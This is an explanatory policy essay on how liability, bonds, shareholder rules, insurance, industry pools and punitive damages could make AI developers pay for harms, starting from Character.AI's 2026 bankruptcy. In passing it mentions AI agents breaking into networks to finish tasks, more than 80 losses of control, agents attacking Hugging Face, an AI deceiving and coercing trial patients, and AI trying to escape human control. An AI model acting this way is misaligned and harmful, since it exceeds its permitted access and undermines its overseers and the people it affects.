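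On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure for reorganising or selling a company in financial trouble. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

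Character.ai's operating costs alone would probably have ruined it. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to a declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. That is about $9.5 million a month, and its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. Even in its best month, it would have been more than $4 million short before paying any legal fees. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. The case is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits destroy healthy AI companies, but it does suggest that a company's valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because the value can disappear before their claims are settled.

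Disney, which had once demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters, won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million, its opening bid. The licence comes with some of Character.AI's own legal claims. The app, the brand and the AI models went to a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids total about $52 million, or 2% of what Google had paid two years earlier.

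The court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors is behind Smirks and Pangs, and that 42 state attorneys general have tried to block the sale because the company holds children's private conversations. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18.

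### What is left for people with claims

The bankruptcy filing automatically halted private lawsuits against the company. State attorneys general can usually pursue theirs to a judgment, but they can't collect any money outside the bankruptcy. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The new owner would then run the same app without owing anything to people the app had already hurt. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its bid was still $10 million, required the court to find the buyer not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale.

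People with claims therefore depend mainly on the sale money. The costs of the bankruptcy and secured lenders, who have rights over particular assets, are paid first, and injured people generally share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Suppose the sales bring in $45 million, and $15 million goes to bankruptcy costs and secured lenders. If the company owes $50 million to its ordinary business creditors and $100 million to injured people, each group receives 20 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million award gets $1 million. Legislators could put injured people ahead of the ordinary business creditors, which would raise their share to 30 cents on the dollar. Putting them ahead of secured lenders as well would do more, because lenders that might lose their money would ask about safety before lending.

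Families who discover a harm later may still have a claim against the new owner. General Motors sold its business free of existing claims in its 2009 bankruptcy, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that owners of cars with faulty ignition switches could sue the new company because nobody had properly notified them of the sale. That ruling does not bind the Delaware court, but a parent who never heard of the Character.AI sale could make a similar argument.

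Anyone with a good claim against Google or the founders can still bring it, because the bankruptcy does not in itself protect them. Recovering the 2024 payments to shareholders would be harder. Federal bankruptcy law lets creditors challenge certain payments from the two years before the filing, but the Google deal was made two months before that period. State law generally allows four years, but creditors would have to show, for example, that the payments had left the company with too little money for its business. That is difficult to argue because the company survived for another two years.

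### When owners have more to lose

If limited liability makes companies careless, owners who have more to lose should run safer businesses. The finance scholars Pat Akey and Ian Appel tested this with pollution data in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). American law makes companies pay to clean up their toxic waste, but regional federal courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay for a subsidiary. Some made the parent pay if it could have controlled the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough, and that the parent pays only if there are grounds to pierce the corporate veil or if it ran the polluting plant itself.

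The decision gave parent companies new protection in regions with the stricter rule and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' plants in the two kinds of region before and after the decision. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents had gained protection. The plants were not producing more, so emissions probably rose because the plants had invested less in reducing pollution.

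This resembles the situation of an AI group that puts dangerous work in a subsidiary, and it suggests that managers respond to what the parent might owe. The effect may differ in size for AI companies. Plants release pollution every day, and their managers know roughly how much, whereas a serious AI accident may happen once or never, which makes it easier to ignore.

From the 1860s until the 1930s, if an American national bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Many states applied this rule, called double liability, to the banks they regulated, while others limited shareholders' losses to their investment.

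*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, by Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter and colleagues, compares about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. The banks were of similar size and in neighbouring states with different liability rules. Those whose shareholders had only limited liability got into distress 29% more often than those whose shareholders could owe more. The economists also used national banks, which faced the same rules everywhere, to check that the difference did not simply reflect weaker local economies.

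In an earlier study, Richard Grossman also found that double liability made banks more cautious in normal times, but he found no benefit during widespread financial distress. The comparison of neighbouring states is probably more reliable on this point, because banks on either side of a border faced similar conditions. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found that the officials who wound up failed national banks collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders. Double liability therefore deterred risky banking even though it was far from a full guarantee.

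Bank shareholders were often local people who knew the managers, or were the managers. Venture capital funds that sit on a start-up's board are in a similar position, but someone who owns shares in an AI company through an index fund has no practical way to make it safer.

### Minimum capital and bonds

The simplest remedy is to forbid a company from doing dangerous work unless it owns enough to pay for the consequences. A developer with $500 million would have to raise another $167 million before it would choose to buy the safeguard. If the new investors expect 8% a year and the company has to keep the money in government debt that pays 3%, the requirement costs it about $8 million a year. The requirement and the safeguard together cost about $28 million and prevent $60 million of expected harm.

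Requiring the developer to set aside the full $2 billion would cost $75 million a year, more than the harm that the safeguard prevents. The two arguments for making companies pay, deterrence and compensation, therefore favour different amounts. About $667 million is enough to make the developer careful, but it would leave victims more than $1.3 billion short if the accident happened anyway. This gap is a reason to consider compulsory insurance, which can cover more than the company has to set aside, although some losses would exceed any company's means.

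The requirement should count only cash and other assets that keep their value. Character.AI would easily have passed a $500 million test if its 2023 valuation had counted, but passing would have left it no better able to pay its victims in 2026.

To post a bond, a company deposits money with the government or a trustee before it begins, or pays a financial firm to guarantee the sum. Victims can collect from the bond even if the company later pays out everything else to its shareholders. But a developer that posts a $170 million bond out of its existing $500 million still has only $500 million to lose, so it will still refuse the safeguard. The bond changes that decision only if it comes from new investors or a guarantor, who will want to know about the risk before committing money.

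Texas introduced such a requirement for oil and gas companies, which sometimes went bankrupt and left the state to seal their old wells. The amounts were modest, starting at $25,000 for a company with ten wells or fewer. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers left the industry at once, mostly small companies with poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, and environmental results improved sharply.

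Regulators can undo the benefit of requiring money up front by accepting promises instead. Several American states let large coal companies guarantee the restoration of their mines with only their own finances as backing. Three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, with more than $2 billion of these promises between them. The states eventually replaced many of the promises with outside guarantees, but they had to negotiate with companies that could no longer pay. A similar exemption for the largest AI developers would fail when the money was needed, though it would be tempting because they look financially secure today.

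Small companies have good reason to object to both remedies. A start-up with $10 million could not hold $667 million, however careful it was, so the rule would leave the market to a few very large companies. Legislators can meet part of this objection by tying the amount to the danger. A company that uses a model to write product descriptions needs no bond, while one that tests hacking agents needs a large one, even if the company is new. A small company could also rent a model from a developer that accepts joint liability for the result.

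Some small companies that do dangerous work safely would still be unable to raise the money, and the rule would harm them and their customers. But without it, small companies have an unearned advantage over large ones. In the diagnosis example, the developer with $500 million makes a profit only because third parties bear $60 million a year in expected losses that it could never pay for.

Open-weight models pose a different difficulty because copies remain in use for years and the developer cannot recall them. A volunteer group could not leave money on deposit indefinitely for a model that it gives away. The deposit requirement could end after a few years and apply only to models above a certain level of dangerous ability, which few volunteer groups can afford to train. Large companies that release such models could pay. A non-profit that reached that level might have to find a sponsor or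 withhold the weights. Whether withholding them would be a loss depends mostly on how dangerous the model is, which a guarantor would have to investigate.

### Making parents and shareholders pay

Making a parent company liable for its subsidiaries would remove the advantage of putting dangerous work in a small company. The Bestfoods test discourages parents from closely supervising a subsidiary's plant, because doing so may make them liable. European competition law has a better rule. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a company that joins a price-fixing cartel, the law presumes that the parent had decisive influence over it, and the parent has to prove otherwise to avoid the fine. Under such a rule, an AI group would gain nothing by staying ignorant of what its laboratory was doing.

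Parent liability would not have applied to Google, which never owned Character.AI. If parent companies were liable for their subsidiaries, more companies might copy Google's 2024 deal and take a start-up's staff and technology without its liabilities. Legislators could require the parties to such deals to leave part of the price in a protected account for several years. Buyers and sellers of whole companies often agree to this already. If Google and Character.AI had set aside a tenth of the $2.7 billion, $270 million would have been available for claims, about five times what the auction raised.

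The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman went further in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), proposing that shareholders pay whatever the company cannot, each in proportion to the shares they own. The rule would apply only to harms such as accidents and pollution, so lenders and suppliers could still collect only from the company. If the developer with $500 million caused the $2 billion accident, its shareholders would owe $1.5 billion. A fund with 20% of the shares would pay $300 million, and a saver whose shares were worth $500 would pay $1,500.

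Each shareholder owes only a fixed part, so nobody has to worry about how rich the others are. This removes one of the main reasons for limited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman expected share prices to fall when a company took large risks with other people's safety, making it harder for the company to raise money long before any accident. To stop owners from escaping liability by selling, their rule holds liable whoever held the shares when victims sued, or when managers first realised that lawsuits were very likely, if that was earlier. In the Character.AI case, the investors who left in August 2024 would owe part of the damages only if the company's managers expected claims like Garcia's by then.

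A $1,500 bill is harsh for a small saver, and collecting it from each of a million people would use up much of the money. Double liability would be gentler. The saver would owe at most another $500, and all the shareholders together at most another $500 million. The owners would then have $1 billion at stake, enough to make the safeguard worth buying. Even if victims could collect only half of the extra amount, as happened with the national banks, the total would be $750 million and the safeguard would still be worth buying.

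Joseph Grundfest, a legal scholar and former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, raised a more serious objection in 1992. He argued that investors who could not be forced to pay, such as foreigners and shell companies with no other assets, would value risky shares more highly than everyone else and end up owning them. Victims would then have a right to sue shareholders whom no court could force to pay. Because evasion would cost money, pension funds and large domestic investors might not bother for a small risk, but they would have good reason to if the possible bill ran to billions.

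Foreign ownership is a reason to prefer bonds to shareholder liability, because a government can require the bond before a company sells its system in the country, and it doesn't matter afterwards who owns the shares or where the owners live. The government still can't reach foreign developers who release open-weight models but do no business in the country, so in those cases it could demand a bond only from deployers.

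## Insurance and industry-funded compensation

A developer that could not pay for a $2 billion accident may be able to afford insurance against one. Under a compulsory insurance law, it could not release its system until an insurer had promised to compensate the victims. The insurer would have good reason to assess how dangerous the system was, charge more if the danger was greater, and turn away a developer that left out basic precautions. Massachusetts has required car owners to insure their liability since 1927, and almost every other American state followed. Weil supports a similar law for AI, under which the amount of insurance required would rise with a model's dangerous abilities.

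### The premium as an incentive

With insurance, the developer with $500 million in assets pays for the whole risk through yearly premiums. A fair premium equals the expected loss, so $2 billion of cover would cost $80 million a year without the $20 million safeguard and $20 million a year with it.

The table compares this policy with less effective ones. The costs include the premium, the safeguard if the developer buys it, and the expected damages the developer would pay from its own assets.

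| Insurance | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $25 million | Does without |
| $2 billion, and the insurer can check for the safeguard | $80 million | $40 million | Buys it |
| $2 billion, but the insurer cannot check | $80 million | $100 million | Does without |
| $300 million, and the insurer can check | $32 million | $28 million | Buys it |
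| $50 million, and the insurer can check | $22 million | $25.5 million | Does without |

Insurers also have to cover their own costs and make a profit. If the insurer added a quarter to the premium for full cover, the developer would pay $100 million without the safeguard or $25 million with it, so it would still buy the safeguard. Insurance is cheaper than setting aside the full $2 billion, which would cost $75 million a year, because the same capital can back many customers, provided they do not all have accidents at once. Full cover would also keep the developer out of medical diagnosis, just as strict liability did when the developer could pay for any accident.

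An insurer that cannot check whether a developer has the safeguard has to charge the same premium either way, so the developer gains nothing by buying it. Insurance can even make a rich company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A developer with more than $2 billion would buy the safeguard if it had no insurance, but with full cover from an insurer that cannot check, it would save $20 million a year by dropping the safeguard. The usual remedy is a deductible, but here it would have to exceed $667 million, which is more than the smaller developer owns.

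Careful developers also overpay when insurers cannot tell them from careless ones. If half of all developers had the safeguard and everyone paid the average premium of $50 million, each careful developer would pay $30 million too much. Careful developers would drop the insurance if they could, and the premium would rise towards $80 million for those who stayed. A law that makes insurance compulsory keeps careful developers insured, but they then subsidise their careless rivals.

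Small policies have a different weakness, which is that they give the developer too little reason to adopt the safeguard. With $50 million of cover, an accident costs the developer and its insurer a combined $550 million, so the safeguard saves them only $16.5 million a year. A $300 million policy is enough to change the developer's decision, but the victims of a $2 billion accident would still have $1.2 billion in uncompensated losses.

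Insurance becomes much more expensive when many customers could have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will exceed 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so $200 million is nearly always enough.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a defect that hits them all. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must keep $10 billion available in case the defect appears. If holding that money costs 5% a year, it adds almost $500 million a year to total premiums. Each company then pays about $600,000 instead of $100,000 for the same expected loss.

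### Can insurers inspect AI companies?

Insurers have improved safety in other industries. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. State and local governments have since turned many of its model codes into law. Car insurers have also paid for crash tests that influence how manufacturers design cars.

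Insurance against hacking and data loss is a closer but less encouraging precedent for AI. According to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which CSIS summarises, these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. An insurer that insists on an inspection can lose the customer to one that only sends a questionnaire. Insurers may also have helped to finance the attackers by reimbursing ransoms.

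A compulsory insurance law would therefore need to require every insurer to carry out minimum inspections. Inspecting developers would be most worthwhile, because an insurer can afford to spend $2 million a year finding out whether a developer's premium should be $80 million or $20 million, but cannot afford to send an engineer to a florist whose premium is $2,000. The main difficulty is that a developer may replace or update its model within months, so an inspection could go out of date quickly, whereas a crash test remains useful for as long as the car is on sale.

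Some institutions for checking AI systems already exist or are about to start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer, requires customers to meet its own safety standard and has outsiders test them every quarter. Connecticut plans to license up to five independent verification organisations in a pilot from July 2027. CSIS favours this approach in a paper sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the approach.

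### The market in 2025 and 2026

Most ordinary business policies don't mention AI, and insurers have started to exclude it from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have applied to state regulators to exclude AI. The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

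An insurer may not use an exclusion even after it is approved. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. But some of the wording is very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover over a false accusation. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

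In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because many of those policies were never meant to cover the risk they were paired with. Product liability and general liability policies could still cover injuries and damage to physical property caused by AI defects. Victims of those losses are better protected than a business whose data an AI agent has destroyed.

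Specialist insurers offer cover for AI, but in small amounts. Armilla's policies go up to $25 million per customer and AIUC's up to $50 million. The deployer in the $100 million example owed $30 million and had $5 million, so Armilla's largest policy would have covered exactly the difference. Neither company's largest policy would cover more than 2.5% of a $2 billion loss.

The largest developers can buy more insurance, but still not enough for a major accident. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. An executive at Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged it, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover developers of AI models. He was most worried about a developer's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

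When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also said that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list even unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

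Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not pay for all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is firmer evidence that the company's insurance is limited. Anthropic also discloses in its IPO filing that it has promised some other parties indemnities with no upper limit.

Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. A captive that holds only the developer's own money does not increase the total that victims can collect, although it may keep that money away from other creditors. It increases the total only if it buys further insurance from outside insurers.

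Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears that AI is uninsurable to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as one did for hacking. They are probably right about ordinary losses, for which insurers will gradually collect the data they need. But more data will not make a defect in a widely used model less likely to harm thousands of customers at once.

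### How nuclear operators insure one another

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until 2065. The act originally combined private insurance with a government guarantee. In 1975 Congress began replacing the guarantee with a pool that the operators pay for.

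The system now works in three stages:

1. The operator's own insurer pays first. Owners buy $500 million of private cover for each reactor site, according to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, all large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million each. Operators pay nothing into this pool until an accident happens. There are 95 reactors in it, so it can raise about $15 billion. The NRC also provides for a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.
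3. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing more. Congress has to consider whether to provide further relief, but it has not promised any particular amount.

| Who pays | $300 million accident | $10 billion accident | $30 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's insurer | $300 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| All 95 reactors | $0 | $9.5 billion, or $100 million each | $15.8 billion, or $166 million each |
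| Victims, unless Congress helps | $0 | $0 | $13.7 billion |

No accident has yet required money from the pool. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first $500 million.

### Mutual policing and the cap

Operators have a financial reason to watch one another, because an accident at one plant could cost the owner of ten others more than $1.6 billion. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect and rate members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the operators as "hostages of each other". Plants became much more reliable over the following decades.

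The pool probably deserves only part of the credit. Congress had created it four years before the operators founded the institute, which they did only after Three Mile Island had turned the public against them. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident. But the institute's history shows that competitors will accept inspection by their peers when one member's failure threatens them all.

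The pool also weakens operators' incentive to prevent accidents. If an operator causes one, the other members pay most of the bill, and the operator contributes no more per reactor than a member that did everything right. The earlier government guarantee had a similar flaw. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government based its fees on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by making the plant safer.

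Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because operators keep the income from nuclear power while others bear the largest losses. The cap also removes the financial reason to limit the damage from the worst accidents. An improvement that cut the damage from $50 billion to $20 billion would save the industry nothing, because both amounts exceed the cap. Losses of this size are possible, since Japanese compensation payments after the Fukushima accident exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times what the American pool could raise.

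The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are, which nobody knows. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at more than $20 million per reactor a year, while in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000.

Victims may nevertheless do better under the cap. They lose the right to sue for more, but that right would not help them once the operator had run out of money. If an operator with $5 billion in assets had unlimited liability but no pool behind it, the victims of a $10 billion accident would collect at most $5 billion plus any insurance it had. Under Price-Anderson they can collect all $10 billion.

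Weil rejects the model for AI because it treats liability mainly as a way to compensate victims. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not an advanced AI system, so AI developers or their insurers should bear the risk of the worst accidents themselves.

### Compensation without a defendant

In 1986, as lawsuits were driving vaccine manufacturers out of the market, Congress set up the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A tax on each dose funds it, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness or a defect. An official table lists known injuries and how soon they appear, and if a claim matches the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused the injury. The program has paid out more than $5 billion.

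In return, claimants have to apply to the program before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all. Congress also capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000. The tax is the same for safer and riskier vaccines, so the program relies on regulators to keep vaccines safe.

A similar fund could help with AI losses that are too small for a lawsuit or impossible to trace. Paying $10 to each of the hundred thousand users in the earlier example who had to change their access tokens would cost $1 million, which a levy of ten cents on each of 10 million AI subscriptions would raise. The fund would suit only losses that follow a recognisable pattern, because someone has to draw up the table. If investigators later identify the developer responsible, the fund should be able to recover the money from that developer, so that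 careful developers don't pay for losses caused by careless ones.

### A pool for AI developers

A July 2026 report from AIUC, written with people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches a Price-Anderson system for AI. Each developer would cover roughly the first $500 million, and an industry pool would hold in the low tens of billions of dollars.

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Suppose five of them form such a pool and one causes the $2 billion accident. After its insurer has paid $500 million, each member pays $300 million. If the responsible developer had the safeguard, each of the other four would save an average of $9 million a year, so they have good reason to insist on it. The developer and its insurer would together save $24 million, more than the safeguard's $20 million cost. With 20 members, each would pay only $75 million. The developer and its insurer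 would then save about $17 million, less than the safeguard costs, so they would have no financial reason to adopt it without pressure from the other members. A larger pool should therefore make the responsible member pay a bigger share.

Equal contributions would be unfair because AI products differ. A company that sells translation software should not pay as much as one that tests hacking agents. Contributions could depend on a model's dangerous abilities, but somebody would have to measure these again with each major release. Inspectors could concentrate on what changes more slowly than the models, such as how a company isolates its tests and who responds to an alert. Doing both better would have helped OpenAI in the summer of 2026, whichever model it was testing.

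Developers also compete more fiercely than most nuclear operators do. Members could use inspections to learn one another's secrets, or set entry conditions so strict that no newcomer could join. Using independent inspectors and having a regulator control admission would reduce both risks.

The nuclear pool relies on operators being able to pay after an accident, which is a riskier assumption for AI developers. If five developers backed a $20 billion pool, each would owe up to $4 billion, and a serious accident might frighten investors away from all of them just when they had to pay. American states that accepted such promises from coal companies learned that they can be worth little when a company goes bankrupt. An AI pool should therefore collect part of the money in advance and require bank guarantees for the rest.

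CSIS also points out that a nuclear accident happens at a known site, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies. The law would have to define in advance which losses count as one accident. Unclear wording can delay payment for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed until January 2024 whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's $1.4 billion claim for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

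With these changes, a pool could work for accidents costing up to tens of billions of dollars, at least among developers that a government can compel to join. It could also pay victims before anyone established whose agent harmed them. Foreign developers that publish open-weight models would not contribute, so members would have to decide whether to cover accidents involving those models.

A pool does not need a cap on liability. Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents to attract investment in nuclear power, but AI developers have raised enormous sums without such a cap. If an accident cost $30 billion and the pool paid $20 billion, the developer responsible could still owe the remaining $10 billion, up to everything it owned.

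## Harms too large to compensate

A risk is uninsurable when the possible harm is so large that no award or insurance policy could in practice cover it. An industry pool of $20 billion would cover only 2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a more contagious and deadly virus. In the most extreme case, compensation would be impossible because no courts or victims would be left.

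Nobody knows exactly how large a harm insurance can cover. In an April 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest existing policies at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so $10 billion would compensate for about 1,000 deaths. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) puts the limit at $20 billion, for companies that combine several large policies. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much but that it would bankrupt most AI start-ups. America's property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but that money also has to back all their other policies.

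Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one could not, with the riskier companies paying more. Like the nuclear pool, this would raise the amount victims could collect and give competitors a reason to watch one another. But victims still could not collect more than the industry's combined wealth, and a large enough catastrophe might destroy much of that wealth too.

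A catastrophe on this scale makes every developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. Suppose a developer with $500 million is about to release an agent that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $5,000. A safeguard that halved the risk for $1 million would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the developer only $2,500. Even a developer with $20 billion would save only $100,000.

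### Paying for the catastrophe in advance

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could collect compensation. He would therefore make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. The proposal works as follows:

1. An AI system causes harm that the developer can afford to pay for, and the victims sue.
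2. The court awards them ordinary damages for their losses.
3. The jury considers whether the same kind of failure could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. It estimates how likely and how large that catastrophe was, based on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
4. The jury adds punitive damages, set so that the developer could have expected, before the release, to pay the full expected cost of the catastrophe.

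Suppose the agent in the example also has a 1% chance of breaking into another company's network and doing $10 million of damage. If that happens, the court adds $1 billion to the ordinary damages, because a 1% chance of paying $1 billion costs $10 million on average. The developer then has as much reason to avoid the catastrophe as it would if it could pay for one.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and recruits patients by deception and coercion. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each patient receives an extra $20 million. However, the developer would have expected to pay the full $2 billion only if the harm to the patients was practically certain. If that harm had a 10% chance of happening, the developer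 would have expected to pay only $200 million, and the awards would need to be ten times larger.

A formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can correct for this. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is all the ordinary damages the developer should have expected to cause. In the break-in, N is $10 million, CP is $10 million and CT is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If the last fraction is 1, the award is $1 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done. That would raise CT to $10 million and reduce the award to $10 million, so the developer would have expected to pay only $100,000. The jury therefore has to estimate the chance of the small accident as well as the chance of the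 catastrophe.

### Which accidents should count

The last fraction in the formula expresses Weil's main condition, that precautions against the small harm must also reduce the large one. EP measures how much precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe relative to how much they reduce the plaintiff's expected harm. If they halve both, EP is 1. If they halve the expected harm but reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the smaller harms the system might cause.

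An agent that breaks into a network to finish its task would probably score high, because the remedies, teaching agents to respect limits and isolating them better, should also make larger disasters less likely. An airline chatbot that misquotes a fare would score close to zero, because the airline can fix the problem by checking answers against its price list, which does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

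Without this condition, a developer might suppress the small accidents and leave the large risk in place. The table shows what would happen if juries applied the formula correctly.

| Precaution | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm from the catastrophe | Punitive award after a break-in | Punitive damages the developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 million |
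| Better control of the agent, which halves both risks | 0.5% | $5 million | $1 billion | $5 million |
| A fix that halves only the risk of a break-in | 0.5% | $10 million | $2 billion | $10 million |
| A fix that prevents every break-in but not the catastrophe | 0% | $10 million | None | $0 |

The developer gains almost nothing from the fix that only makes break-ins rarer, because the award doubles when one happens. But a fix that eliminates break-ins also eliminates the punitive damages, while leaving the risk of catastrophe as high as before. Weil acknowledges this weakness. He sees no strong reason to expect this to happen, but thinks it might call for other policies.

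A developer could also hide accidents instead of preventing them. OpenAI might have hesitated to tell Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it if the disclosure had exposed OpenAI to a $1 billion damages award. Weil's proposal would therefore need a strict duty to report accidents, with penalties large enough that developers would expect to lose more by hiding an accident than by reporting it.

### Catastrophes that give no warning

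Weil's proposal fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller accident first. He doesn't think many accidents are necessary. In principle, none has to happen if developers expect that one is likely and take precautions to avoid it. He says in the AXRP interview that an AI system may reveal its faults early because it pursues only its immediate task, or because it tries to escape human control and fails.

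The more than 80 losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI support him on this point. Frequent accidents also keep each award affordable. If a developer should have expected 80 such incidents, each harming someone who sued, awards of $125,000 per incident would be enough to bring forward the $10 million.

The award must be larger if the smaller accident is rarer. If the break-in had a chance of only 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. A developer that can pay $20 billion faces the full expected cost of $10 million only if the chance is at least 1 in 2,000. For a developer that can pay $500 million, the chance must be at least 1 in 50. Compulsory insurance would help, but some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages and would have to change that rule.

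Crimes that people commit with AI may give less warning than runaway agents do. If the police stop someone who is using a model to design a virus, the public has had a near miss, but nobody was injured, so nobody can sue.

### Can a jury estimate the odds?

Weil suggests that outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research could estimate the risk from each route to a catastrophe by multiplying the chance that a system is able to follow that route by the chance that it would if able. For example, if there is a 1% chance that an agent is able to shut down a country's power grid, and a 0.1% chance that it would if able, the risk is 1 in 100,000. Adding up the risks from the known routes gives a minimum for the total risk.

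Experts would still disagree widely. If one puts the probability at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the punitive award for the break-in could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and highly variable, and warns that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such estimates, even if nobody states them. A regulator has to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed. He also argues that large errors by juries are acceptable as long as their awards aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

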